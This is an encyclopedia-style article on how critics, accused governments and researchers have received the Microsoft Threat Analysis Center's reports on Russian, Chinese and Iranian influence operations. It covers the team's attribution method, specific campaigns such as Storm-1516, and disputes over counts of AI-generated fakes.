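# Criticism and reception of the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center's reports on AI disinformation

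## What the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center publishes and how it decides who is responsible

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) is a Microsoft team that tracks state influence operations, which are covert, organised efforts by a government to shape what people in another country think or do. In its reports, the team accuses Russia, China and Iran of running such operations, increasingly with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The three governments deny the charges, and critics elsewhere dispute the evidence, the motive behind the reports, or Microsoft's fitness to make such accusations.

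### The team

MTAC grew out of Miburo, a company that Clint Watts founded to detect foreign information operations. Microsoft (2022) announced on 14 June 2022 that it would buy Miburo and completed the purchase on 1 July. Microsoft already tracked state hackers, and it wanted Miburo's analysts, who worked in 16 languages, to help it see how governments combine hacking with propaganda.

Before joining MTAC, Watts was a US Army infantry officer, an FBI special agent and executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, and then a consultant to the FBI, according to the Milken Institute's short biography *Clint Watts*. He was also one of the people behind Hamilton 68, a public dashboard of supposedly Russia-linked Twitter activity, and critics now hold his involvement against MTAC. Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today’s nation-state threats* (2025) reports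 that MTAC's analysts come from academia, journalism and think tanks as well as government, and that each speaks at least one language besides English.

Microsoft first called the team the Digital Threat Analysis Center (DTAC), so older documents use that name. On its page for the team, Microsoft now says the team has two jobs, tracking state influence campaigns and the malicious use of AI. It also lists sharing intelligence with democratic governments among the team's commitments, so MTAC has never claimed to be neutral between the states it accuses and the states they target.

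The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), a separate team with a similar name, investigates state hacking. When a hack feeds an influence operation, such as when someone steals documents to leak them, MTAC uses MSTIC's technical findings and adds the political context. Many influence operations involve no hacking, so MTAC has to use other kinds of evidence for those.

### The grid of evidence

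Attribution means deciding who is behind an operation. MTAC takes its method from Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations*, a three-page white paper dated 31 January 2023. Microsoft seems to have posted it only in July 2024, judging by its web address, and every page is still marked "Microsoft Confidential".

According to the white paper, investigators depend on technical traces to attribute a hack, but an influence operation may leave few of these because its operators can hide behind proxy servers, virtual private networks and encrypted messaging. Analysts therefore combine whatever traces they have with the behaviour of the accounts involved and the political context. Microsoft calls this "an imperfect science" because several countries often want the same thing, and a country can run a "false flag" operation designed to look like the work of another.

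Microsoft adapted the framework from Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), a joint report of two research centres, one linked to NATO and the other devoted to countering hybrid threats. By 2022 Google, Facebook and Twitter had announced more than 350 takedowns of coordinated manipulation, usually saying who was to blame. Pamment and Smith started from the view that this practice did not work, and Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* summarises their verdict on such attributions as "dysfunctional". They sorted evidence by type and by who can access it. Microsoft kept three types of evidence and two types of source, which makes a grid of six cells. The examples here come from the white paper, slightly reworded.

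| | Technical evidence | Behavioral evidence | Contextual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open source** (anyone can collect it) | The registered owner of a website's domain | Accounts that repost one another's material in a regular pattern | Which country stands to gain from the story |
| **Proprietary source** (only a company holds it) | The email and internet addresses behind an account | Activity inside a closed or private group | Patterns in a platform's records of operations it attributed earlier |

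Pamment and Smith also allow for classified sources, but MTAC does not consider classified material when it decides on an attribution. Microsoft expected to base most attributions on open sources alone and to add its own telemetry (the data that its products and services send back) "at times". It made this forecast seven months after buying Miburo, and the white paper contains no count of cases to check it against.

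Microsoft has less proprietary evidence than the table row suggests. The company that runs a platform holds the data on login addresses and private-group activity. Microsoft owns LinkedIn but not YouTube, Telegram or X, so MTAC, like other outsiders, has no inside data on campaigns on those sites unless the operators use Microsoft's products or the platform shares its data.

Microsoft's white paper uses the original 2022 version of the framework. Smith, Pamment and colleagues later tested the framework on real Russian campaigns in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, and the Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* presents an updated version.

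### How sure is sure

After gathering evidence, the analysts are supposed to say how well it supports the conclusion. Microsoft borrowed its scale for this from US intelligence, citing the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.

High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the question allows a solid judgment. Such a judgment may still be wrong, according to the white paper. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, too fragmentary to support a firm conclusion, or from sources whose credibility is in serious doubt. Analysts should also write "probably" or "likely" and use verbs such as "judge" and "assess".

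The grid helps analysts organise their judgment, but the white paper has no rule for converting a completed grid into a rating on the confidence scale. Microsoft does not say how many cells analysts must fill to rate an attribution as high confidence, or whether a domain registration outweighs a political motive. Two careful analysts could therefore fill in the same cells and arrive at different ratings. This is probably unavoidable in this kind of work, and intelligence agencies have the same problem.

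Microsoft also does not always follow its own advice on wording. On 3 February 2023, three days after the date on the white paper, it published *Iran responsible for Charlie Hebdo attacks* (2023). A group calling itself Holy Souls had claimed to have the personal details of more than 200,000 customers of the French satirical magazine, and had offered to sell the data for 20 bitcoin. Microsoft attributed the operation to an Iranian state group that it then called NEPTUNIUM.

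An outsider could have collected much of the evidence in the post. Dozens of French-language accounts, many of them new and with few followers, posted identical screenshots of a defaced website before the hack had received much coverage. The magazine had announced a contest for cartoons ridiculing Iran's Supreme Leader a month earlier. The tactics also matched a pattern that the FBI had described in October 2022. In the grid's terms, this is open-source behavioral and contextual evidence. Microsoft added that the attribution rested on "a larger set of intelligence" available to the team, but did not describe that intelligence. The post reproduces the grid without marking any cells, assigns no confidence level, and states the attribution in its headline without a qualifier such as "probably."

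In daily practice, the analysts rely heavily on recognizing actors they have seen before. Microsoft explained in its 2025 article that MTAC uses "actor" to mean a set of activities that share techniques and infrastructure and push a consistent message at a particular audience. Actors stick with what works, so the team rarely encounters a new one. During the 2024 US election, analysts could be "quite sure" who had made a piece of content within minutes of seeing it.

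That is believable, since people who follow one of these groups for long learn to recognize it. But if analysts attribute a new operation because it resembles old ones, an early mistake carries over to every later operation that looks similar, and a good imitator can mislead them. Quick recognition is safest when other evidence, such as company records or a platform's login data, has established the original link.

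### Storm-1516, from a planted video to American readers

The group that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 shows what a reader of an MTAC report actually gets. ("Storm" and a number is Microsoft's label for a group that is new or that it has not fully identified.) MTAC described the group's method in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), a report of 17 April 2024. The stories were mostly about Ukraine, and the route went like this:

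1. Someone posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist tells a false story in a video, on a channel set up for the purpose.
2. Websites that look unconnected, but that the group runs or has ties to, cover the video as news. Some are based in the Middle East and Africa. Others publish in English, under names such as DC Weekly, The Intel Drop and the misspelt "Miami Chronical".
3. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers pass the coverage on.
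4. After some days or weeks, Americans repeat and repost the story, probably without knowing where it began.

MTAC calls the process laundering because each step moves the reader further from the source. An investigator has to trace the steps in reverse, from the repost to the website, then to the video, and finally to whoever ordered it.

The April report covers the first parts of that process fairly well. The repeated sequence of video, website and amplifier is open-source behavioral evidence. The themes are open-source contextual evidence, because the stories attack Ukraine and its president, and Russia gains if American support for Ukraine weakens. The report offers almost no open-source technical evidence. MTAC names three websites, so others can look up the registrations, but it publishes no domain records, company filings or payments that tie those sites to Russia. As far as a reader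 can tell, the report includes no proprietary evidence.

The report's published evidence on Storm-1516 fills two of the six cells. For the most important step, linking the video to the Russian state, it offers only the words "Russia-affiliated", with no confidence level. MTAC may well have had more evidence than it published, but readers cannot tell, and researchers have complained about this kind of gap. In a general passage, the report makes the much more specific claim that the most prolific Russian groups are backed by or affiliated with Russia's Presidential Administration, but it cites no source.

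In the same report, MTAC wrote that it had found all three countries using generative AI since the summer of 2023, but that the resulting content had rarely reached many people and had deceived an audience in only a few cases. The fear that polished deepfake videos would cause mass deception had "not borne out", it wrote. Fake news stories with a real outlet's logo pasted on got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed. MTAC was more worried about faked audio, genuine footage with small AI additions, and fakes of people the audience did not know well, such as local election workers.

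### The publication record

In Microsoft's archive of posts about the team, Watts first appears as its general manager in December 2022, writing about a possible Russian cyber offensive against Ukraine that winter. Posts in 2023 covered Iran, Russia's part in African coups, and China and North Korea.

Much of the team's public output then focused on the US presidential election. MTAC issued its first election report in November 2023 and its second, which included the account of Storm-1516, in April 2024. Watts wrote about Iranian activity in August and about Russian efforts against the Harris-Walz campaign in September. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), published on 23 October, was the fifth and last election report before the vote. MTAC also published a report in June 2024 on Russian attempts to disrupt the Paris Olympics.

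After that the stand-alone reports seem to stop. In March 2026 MTAC's own page listed none newer than October 2024, and in July 2026 Microsoft's list of posts by Watts also ended at October 2024. The team continued, and Microsoft was describing its analysts' work in August 2025. Findings that MTAC would once have published separately now appear in the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft's annual survey of all the kinds of threat it sees. Microsoft (2025), that year's edition, has a section on states' abuse of AI in influence operations. Klepper (2025), in *Microsoft*, an Associated Press story, reported the edition's most widely repeated figure, which was that in July 2025 the company had identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over ten times the number seen in 2023. That figure and MTAC's cautious conclusion of April 2024 can both be true,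 because the figure counts how often fake content was created and the conclusion was about how many people such content reached.

The next edition, Microsoft (2026), came out on 1 October 2026, the same date as *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026). It covers the year to June 2026 and has a chapter on AI and a section on nation-state threats. Its opening statement mainly describes how AI changes hacking and defence, making attacks faster and cheaper to mount, and does not mention fake content.

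The change of format makes MTAC's work harder for outsiders to check. A yearly total gives them much less to examine than an election report, in which MTAC named groups, websites and individual stories.

MTAC does not appear to have published a report on the US midterm elections of November 2026, although journalists reported foreign influence efforts before the vote. In October, Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that two senior Democrats had described a classified US intelligence assessment that found Russia trying to harm their party and China again making targeted efforts. Two days later, Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections.

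Watts probably still runs the team. The Council of Europe's *Clint Watts*, an undated biography that was online in June 2026, lists him as general manager of MTAC, and there is no sign of an announcement that he has left. No dated source confirms that he held the post in late 2026.

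## Denials by China, Russia and Iran, and the outside evidence

China, Russia and Iran all deny meddling in other countries' elections. Their replies to particular Microsoft reports are short, and some of the most quoted concern hacking, which is not MTAC's subject.

### The replies

China has replied most often. In September 2020, two years before it bought Miburo, Microsoft announced that it had fended off cyberattacks on both US presidential campaigns, including some by a China-based group that targeted people linked to Joe Biden. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, accused Microsoft of "fabrication" and "creating trouble". According to Hong Kong Free Press, he also accused American technology companies of "installing back doors" and harvesting personal data for security services.

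In September 2023 Microsoft reported that a network of fake accounts, which it believed China controlled, was posting AI-made images aimed at American voters. Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told CNN (2023) that such remarks were "full of prejudice and malicious speculation against China, which China firmly opposes". In February 2024 he rejected "groundless smears and accusations against China", but he was responding to a report on state hackers using AI tools (South China Morning Post, *Microsoft says hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using its OpenAI tools*). He called the claims in MTAC's April 2024 election report "completely groundless and malicious speculation", according to The Edge Malaysia.

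When MTAC published its fifth election report in October 2024, the Chinese embassy said that China "has no intention and will not interfere in the US election" and that the allegations were "full of malicious speculations against China, which China firmly opposes", as quoted in ABC News' *Efforts by Russia, Iran and China to sway US voters may escalate*. That wording is almost identical to a September 2023 statement about a different report.

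Russia's most direct reply concerned the Paris Olympics. MTAC's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024), published on 2 June, described a fake feature film, "Olympics Has Fallen", that used an AI-generated imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. Two days later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the accusations "simply sweeping criticism, which has no basis in argument" and "absolute slander", as translated in NBC DFW's *Kremlin denies Olympics disinformation campaign, calls Microsoft allegation slanderous*. The Russian embassy in Paris denied interfering in France the same day, but AFP's *Kremlin slams Russian Olympic disinfo report as 'slander'* (2024) shows that it was responding to a separate suspicion about coffins that three men had left near the Eiffel Tower.

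Russia seems to have issued only general denials of election interference, none of them specifically about MTAC's reports. Its embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters about the April report, so the Reuters story in Rappler cited a Kremlin promise from the month before not to meddle. The embassy did not immediately reply in October either. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies ‘Baseless’ Claim Russia Behind Fake US Election Video* (2024) reports a denial the embassy issued on 2 November, but this was a response to three US intelligence agencies, which had blamed Russia for a video of a supposed Haitian immigrant who claimed to have voted several times. TASS's *Russian embassy denies allegations of Moscow’s interference in US election* reports that five days later, when asked about bomb threats against polling sites, the embassy complained that American officials "didn't even bother to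 contact us".

According to ABC News, Iran's mission to the United Nations told reporters in October 2024 that the allegations in MTAC's fifth report were "fundamentally unfounded, and wholly inadmissible", and that Iran had no motive or intent to interfere.

### How much a denial is worth

The accused governments have a respectable case. Microsoft is an American company with American military and intelligence customers, and the states it accuses are mostly American adversaries. MTAC ought to prove its charges, but it often publishes too little for anyone to check them. Reuters noted in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft says China may have used AI to sway US voters* that the September 2023 report did not explain in detail how the researchers had traced the posts to China. The shortness of the denials should not count against these governments, because even an innocent government could not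 prove that it doesn't run a set of anonymous accounts, or rebut evidence it has never seen.

This is a good reason to doubt a thinly documented attribution, but not to believe the denial. An innocent government would deny the charge, and so would nearly every guilty one, since covert operations are meant to be deniable. A denial is therefore very weak evidence of innocence and no evidence of guilt. Suppose a reader thinks it 70% likely that a state ran a campaign, and that innocent states always deny such charges while guilty ones do so 95% of the time. After hearing the denial, the reader should still think it about 69% likely that the state ran the campaign.

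A rebuttal would be far more convincing if it included details that others could check, such as records showing that somebody else owned the websites. None of the three governments appears to have published such a rebuttal of an MTAC report. China did publish a detailed rebuttal of Microsoft in 2024, but it was about hacking.

### The Volt Typhoon rebuttal

In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity authorities of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had broken into American critical infrastructure. The case did not involve fake news or covert propaganda, and Microsoft's report came from its general threat intelligence researchers, not MTAC.

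China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) answered with three reports. The first, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), complained that the accusers had described the hackers' methods without giving any details of the attribution. CVERC then tried to do the attribution itself, starting from the 29 distinct malware samples the accusers had listed. It found 13 of them on VirusTotal, Google's public malware scanner, which associated them with five internet addresses. The same five appeared in a report by the security company ThreatMon on Dark Power, a ransomware gang, so CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group. CVERC also found that ThreatMon's list of addresses was missing from the page where it belonged and was hidden under the picture on the back cover.

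The shared addresses are weak evidence because unrelated programs can contact the same address, for instance when it belongs to a large hosting company, and all 13 samples had links to one of the five addresses. ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, said in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims* that the company had removed the addresses because later analysis suggested they might be wrong. He said ThreatMon's findings did not support a connection between the two groups. Trellix, another company whose work CVERC had cited, also rejected the conclusion.

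CVERC replied in *Volt Typhoon III* (October 2024) that the companies had spoken under "tremendous external pressure". It reasonably asked why ThreatMon had deleted a whole page, including server and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, if only some of the data was wrong. But CVERC had cited only an anonymous source at ThreatMon, in its second report in July, for its claim that intelligence agencies had forced the deletion.

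Much of the third report concerns American spying. CVERC described Marble, a secret American software tool that can insert Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic text into a program's code to mislead investigators. That is a real reason for caution if investigators rely on language traces. But CVERC did not show that anyone had used Marble in the Volt Typhoon intrusions. SentinelLABS, the research arm of an American security company, judged in *China's Influence Ops* that the third report offered no new evidence for its claims and reused old leaked documents.

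CVERC's claims about Microsoft's interests were better supported. Two months before it named Volt Typhoon, Microsoft had received its first task orders under a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme, and in 2024 it supplied an AI model to US intelligence agencies for top-secret material. CVERC also pointed out that Microsoft's naming scheme for state hackers had no category for the United States or the four countries that joined its accusation. This suggests that Microsoft is less likely to expose operations by these five countries, but it doesn't show who broke into the networks.

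China's foreign ministry stood behind the rebuttal. In its *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up “Volt Typhoon”* of 15 October 2024, the spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that Volt Typhoon was really an international ransomware gang. Two months later, according to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Taiwan News quotes a former US official who said that the American delegation took this as "a tacit admission". The headline of SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* goes further than the official's words support, and the account comes from unnamed people. If the account is right, China hinted in private at what it denied in public. That would be a reason to give its denials of influence operations little weight, though not evidence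 that it ran any.

### Iran and the Trump campaign

The fullest outside test of an MTAC report came in August 2024. In July the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, had said that Iran was trying to influence the presidential election. The US Institute of Peace's *Microsoft: Iran Trying to Influence U.S. Election* says the agencies also reported Iranian operations to undermine Donald Trump's campaign. On 9 August MTAC reported that a hacking group run by the intelligence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had sent a high-ranking official of a presidential campaign a spear-phishing email, a deceptive message tailored to its target. MTAC did not name the campaign.

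The Trump campaign supplied the name a day later. Politico had been receiving internal campaign documents, and DW reported that the campaign's spokesman, Steven Cheung, said they came from "foreign sources hostile to the United States". The campaign suggested that Iran was responsible but gave few specifics. GZERO Media's *How Iran is messing with the US election* noted, however, that the hack appeared to match the email in Microsoft's report. The campaign claimed more than Microsoft had, since an email to one official does not establish who took the documents. It also had an obvious interest in shifting attention from the documents' contents to the thief.

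Iran's UN mission replied that its government "neither possesses nor harbors any intent or motive to interfere". On 19 August US security agencies, including the FBI, formally accused Iran of cyberattacks on the Trump and Harris campaigns, according to DW's *US intelligence officials blame Iran for Trump, Harris hacks* (2024). The mission called the accusation "unsubstantiated and devoid of any standing", challenged the US government to show its evidence, and said it would "respond accordingly" if it did.

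American officials then gave more details, which MTAC summarised in Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024). On 18 September the agencies stated that Iranian hackers had sent stolen Trump campaign material to people then associated with Joe Biden's campaign and to news organisations. On 27 September the Justice Department indicted three Revolutionary Guard hackers over the operation. The indictment named individuals and set out charges that prosecutors would still have to prove in court. Less than a month later, the Iranian mission responded to MTAC's fifth report with another general denial.

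The American findings were largely, though probably not wholly, independent of Microsoft. US intelligence had described Iran's aims before MTAC published, and the FBI can compel people to hand over records, while Microsoft cannot. But MTAC shares intelligence with governments, and Microsoft may have supplied some of the evidence. Still, the case strongly supports MTAC's most important claim, that Revolutionary Guard hackers targeted a presidential campaign.

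The Iranian hack was a relatively easy case for MTAC, because a hack leaves technical traces that many influence operations do not. MTAC's success there is weak evidence of how often it is right about anonymous videos and websites.

### Checks on the videos and fake news sites

Storm-1516, a Russian group that spreads staged videos through fake news sites, offers a better test of MTAC's attributions. MTAC's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (17 September 2024) attributed to the group a video in which an actor accused Kamala Harris of paralysing a girl in a 2011 hit-and-run. The story had appeared on a website that posed as a San Francisco news outlet and had been created only days earlier. Within a week, ODNI also blamed Russia for staging the video. In October, MTAC judged with moderate confidence that Storm-1516 was behind a video accusing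 Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault. US intelligence officials attributed that video to Russia the same week. The timing does not show whether MTAC and US intelligence worked independently or shared information.

VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, published its own study of Storm-1516 in May 2025. It examined 77 operations and also blamed Russian actors. The agency used Microsoft's name for the group and could draw on earlier research, but this was a separate government's investigation, it covered operations that also targeted France, and the agency does not sell Microsoft products. France supports Ukraine, which is a fair reason to question its motives but does not refute the agency's evidence.

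There is also some support for the Olympics report that Peskov called slander. *Russia-linked operations target Paris 2024 Olympics* (2024), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, uses material that DFRLab collected itself. The lab found 65 posts on X over six weeks, from accounts linked to the Russian operation Doppelganger, that used a hashtag mocking the Games. It also examined a supposed article from the French broadcaster TF1 on a Telegram channel and found no trace of it on TF1's website. These findings show Russia-linked accounts attacking the Games, but the campaign was small, and the findings do not establish who made the fake film.

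US prosecutors provided stronger evidence on Doppelganger, which MTAC calls Ruza Flood. In September 2024 they seized 32 internet domains and disclosed that Russia's Presidential Administration backed the operation. In April, MTAC had claimed without citing a source that the Presidential Administration backed the most prolific Russian groups. MTAC wrote in its September report that the disclosures confirmed connections Microsoft had already observed. Microsoft may have observed them earlier, but the public evidence came from the prosecutors, and it covers Ruza Flood, not Storm-1516.

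OpenAI's support for MTAC is the least independent, because its investigators had Microsoft's published findings to work from and Microsoft was its main investor. MTAC's August report had described Storm-2035, an Iranian network of websites that posed as American news outlets. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had found an "Iranian influence operation" (Fortune, 2024). It had removed ChatGPT accounts that were writing material for Storm-2035. Even so, OpenAI had proprietary evidence that MTAC had not published, because it could see who was using its accounts.

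Official statements can also repeat MTAC's findings without testing them. A State Department reward notice mentioned a set of "TEXASvsUSA" accounts that MTAC had reported in August, and an FBI warning in October discussed the fake news sites from the same report. Unless the agencies had their own evidence, their statements do not independently confirm MTAC's findings. MTAC supported its September 2023 attribution to China partly by citing similar activity that the Justice Department had already traced to China's Ministry of Public Security, so the department's finding cannot also confirm MTAC's.

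### The US government steps back

Many of these checks came from American agencies that have since lost staff or closed. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Abandoning the Fight Against Foreign Information Operations?* describes the closures and cuts. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda abroad, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority. In February 2025 the Justice Department dissolved the FBI task force on foreign influence, and in April Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the Global Engagement Center's successor office. The White House also cut election security programmes at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

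Rubio's reason was that the Global Engagement Center had tried "to censor speech it disagreed with". Just Security's article concedes that some people had carelessly grouped right-wing media with disinformation, but regards the wider censorship accusation as mostly partisan. Whoever is right, the closures make Microsoft's claims harder to test.

The decline was still visible before the 2026 midterms. In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. US intelligence agencies still assessed Russian activity, but in secret. Outside researchers, such as those Bond cited, also continued their work. They can examine a video or a domain registration as well as MTAC can, but they cannot subpoena a hosting company or indict a hacker.

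## Researchers' objections to the evidence, the AI figures and the commercial motive

Independent specialists objected to Microsoft's evidence before MTAC existed. In June 2022 Microsoft published "Defending Ukraine", a 27-page report on Russian hacking and propaganda in the first months of the war. Brad Smith, the company's president, spent much of a day promoting it in Washington, and the New York Times, CNN and others covered it as an accurate picture of a confusing conflict. Suzanne Smalley then interviewed a dozen threat analysts, executives, military practitioners and scholars for CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft’s Ukraine report*, and all of them criticised it. Those she quoted thought Microsoft had made large claims and left out the evidence, though none doubted that Russia was hacking Ukraine.

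### The critics of "Defending Ukraine"

Most of the dozen objected to a passage about a nuclear power plant. Microsoft wrote that the Russian military had "combined cyber and conventional weapons" in assaulting the plant in early March 2022. As support, it said that MSTIC, the Microsoft team that investigates state hacking, had seen a Russian group moving from machine to machine inside the power company's network on 2 March, a day before the military attack. Thomas Rid, who studies Russian intelligence at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the plant is distinct from the company's network and that moving around a network doesn't amount to using a weapon. Ryan Maness of the Naval Postgraduate School doubted the story because Russia wanted to keep the plant working as a means of pressure on Ukraine.

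Christopher Paul, a disinformation researcher at the RAND Corporation, called the source citations "thin to nonexistent". Microsoft credited many of the charts to its own AI for Good Research Lab and gave too little further detail. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, complained that Microsoft attributed various attacks to three Russian intelligence agencies without explaining how it made each attribution, a task even the best analysts find difficult. He thought the company had turned technical research into "a strange lobbying opportunity".

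Michael van Landingham, a former CIA analyst of Russia, asked how Microsoft knew that only 29 percent of Russia's attempted intrusions had succeeded. Microsoft can count only the attempts it notices, and the ones it misses may well be the successful ones. If it saw 100 attempts, of which 29 succeeded, and missed another 20 that all succeeded, the true rate would be 49 out of 120, or 41 percent. If the missed attempts had all failed, the true rate would be lower than 29 percent. Van Landingham wanted Microsoft to discuss what it could and could not see, and how that affected its confidence.

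A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company stood by its findings and had written for policymakers and others "not always steeped in technical details". That is a fair reason to keep the main text plain, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft gave specialists no technical appendix.

SentinelOne competes with Microsoft, so Guerrero-Saade had a commercial interest, but readers can check in the report whether Microsoft explained its attributions. The article mentions no such interest for Rid. He also said he had "the highest respect for MSTIC" and that the report did not reflect the quality of its work, which suggests that the problems arose in turning the investigators' findings into publicity.

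All this is only indirect evidence about MTAC, since Microsoft had not yet completed its purchase of Miburo. However, Microsoft's September 2023 report on East Asia, *Sophistication, scope, and scale*, modelled its index of web traffic to Chinese state media on the Russian index from "Defending Ukraine". The AI for Good Lab built the Chinese index, and Microsoft again did not state where the traffic data came from.

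### The Chinese AI images

The accusation about AI-made images comes from the same East Asia report, Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023). Reuters complained about the limited examples as well as the unexplained attribution. The complaint about examples is justified, since the passage on AI images is a single paragraph with one example, a Statue of Liberty with too many fingers. According to the Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, the statue holds an assault rifle above the caption "THE GODDESS OF VIOLENCE". Microsoft wrote that the new images had drawn "higher levels of engagement" from real users, but gave no numbers or baseline.

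Most of the evidence for Chinese control comes before the discussion of AI, in paragraphs about accounts that posed as American voters ahead of the 2022 midterms. Some had posted in Mandarin before switching languages, and some engaged with other China-aligned accounts immediately after posting. Microsoft also saw a resemblance to a troll farm that the US Justice Department had attributed to China's Ministry of Public Security. Microsoft then described "some suspected Chinese IO [influence operations] assets" that had begun using AI, but did not make clear whether these were the same accounts.

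Five pages later, Microsoft handled a different Chinese network much better, a group of more than 50 news websites for Chinese communities abroad. It linked the sites to the United Front Work Department, a Communist Party body that works to extend the party's influence overseas. The two cases look very different when compared using MTAC's own types of evidence.

| | Accounts posting AI images | News websites for Chinese communities abroad |
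|---|---|---|
| **Technical evidence** | None published | Shared internet addresses; identical developer comments in the page code; over 30 sites using software from a subsidiary of the department's news agency; official records tying at least 14 sites to two companies |
| **Behavioral evidence** | Language switching and mutual amplification, described for a network that may or may not include these accounts | Sites republishing the same articles, often each claiming to be the original source |
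| **Contextual evidence** | Divisive American political themes | Party positions on sensitive subjects, including several hundred articles blaming a US laboratory for COVID-19 |
| **Stated confidence** | None; "suspected" | High |

Microsoft linked to archived copies of some of the website evidence, so outsiders could retrace part of the work. It gave them less to check on the fake accounts, partly because a website's owner and server leave public traces that a fake account on somebody else's platform may not. But Microsoft could still have archived more than one post or reported how many accounts it had examined. It may have withheld account names to avoid alerting the operators or exposing a real American to a false accusation, but it could have given a count without either risk.

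When Reuters asked about the attribution, a Microsoft spokesman said the researchers used a "multifaceted attribution model" and listed the three column headings of the grid in MTAC's white paper. The copy of the white paper now online has a July 2024 address, but an endnote in the September 2023 report links to the white paper at an address dated February 2023. It had therefore probably been public for months by then and was not a belated response to the criticism. The endnote is attached to the passage on the news websites, not the one on AI images.

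The white paper could not have settled the matter, because it describes the kinds of evidence MTAC considers but not the evidence MTAC had about these accounts. Reuters' complaint therefore stands for the AI images. The attribution could still be right, since behaving like a known Chinese network is some evidence of Chinese control. A reader of the published material could reasonably think Chinese control more likely than not, but would have little basis for much more confidence.

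### Counting AI fakes

The 2025 Digital Defense Report counted more than 200 AI fakes in July 2025, but news organisations disagreed about how much the number had risen. Klepper reported "more than double" the number from July 2024, which NDTV's *Microsoft Warns Russia, China And Iran Using AI As Cyber Weapon* shortened to "double" in its subheading. Lily Zhou's story for California Insider put the increase at more than four times. A fourfold rise is also "more than double", so Klepper and Zhou can both be right. If the July 2025 count was just over 200, however, doubling implies about 100 fakes a year earlier, while quadrupling implies about 50.

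Microsoft's report charts the number of "assessed AI content samples" from adversary groups by posting date. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 250, and the text gives no monthly values, so readers have to estimate them from the plot. Microsoft did not define a sample, so one fake video that 300 accounts repost might count as one sample or as 300. It is also unclear whether an article that a person wrote and a chatbot translated would qualify.

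The word "assessed" matters more. Analysts can only assess what they find and have time to examine, so the total depends on their effort as well as on what the adversaries do. Suppose foreign governments posted 1,000 AI-made items in July 2024 and another 1,000 in July 2025. If the analysts caught 5 percent the first time and 20 percent the second, their count would rise from 50 to 200 with no change in the propaganda. In questioning the 29 percent figure, van Landingham asked what share of the whole Microsoft sees, and the same question applies here. Microsoft did not say whether it had added analysts, improved its detection tools or widened its search between 2023 and 2025.

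Some of the possible errors would make the later figures too low rather than too high. AI fakes became harder to recognise over those two years, so the analysts may have missed more of them. The chart also counts items by posting date, so the analysts had two years to find material from July 2023 but less than three months to find material from July 2025. If they kept adding old items as they found them, the latest months would be undercounted.

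A large rise is still very plausible. Generative AI became cheaper and better during the period, and there is evidence from outside Microsoft that propagandists used it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reported that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova had used it to produce articles. Microsoft's chart is therefore probably right about the direction, but the tenfold figure is much less certain and is not a reliable measurement of how much AI propaganda exists. The ten main takeaways of the 2026 edition, as listed on its overview page (Microsoft, 2026), do not include an updated count.

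### Effort and effect

Even a perfect count of fakes would not show whether anyone saw them or whether they changed anyone's mind. Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, makes this argument most directly. She writes in her 2026 essay *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact."

Her main example comes from October 2022, when Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks that had targeted the US midterms. Twitter had connected three of them to China and three to Iran. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of those, or 84 percent, received no likes. One tweet reached 31,303 engagements, and some Iranian accounts found a modest audience on Reddit, but Americans still overwhelmingly dominated the conversations that the networks were trying to enter.

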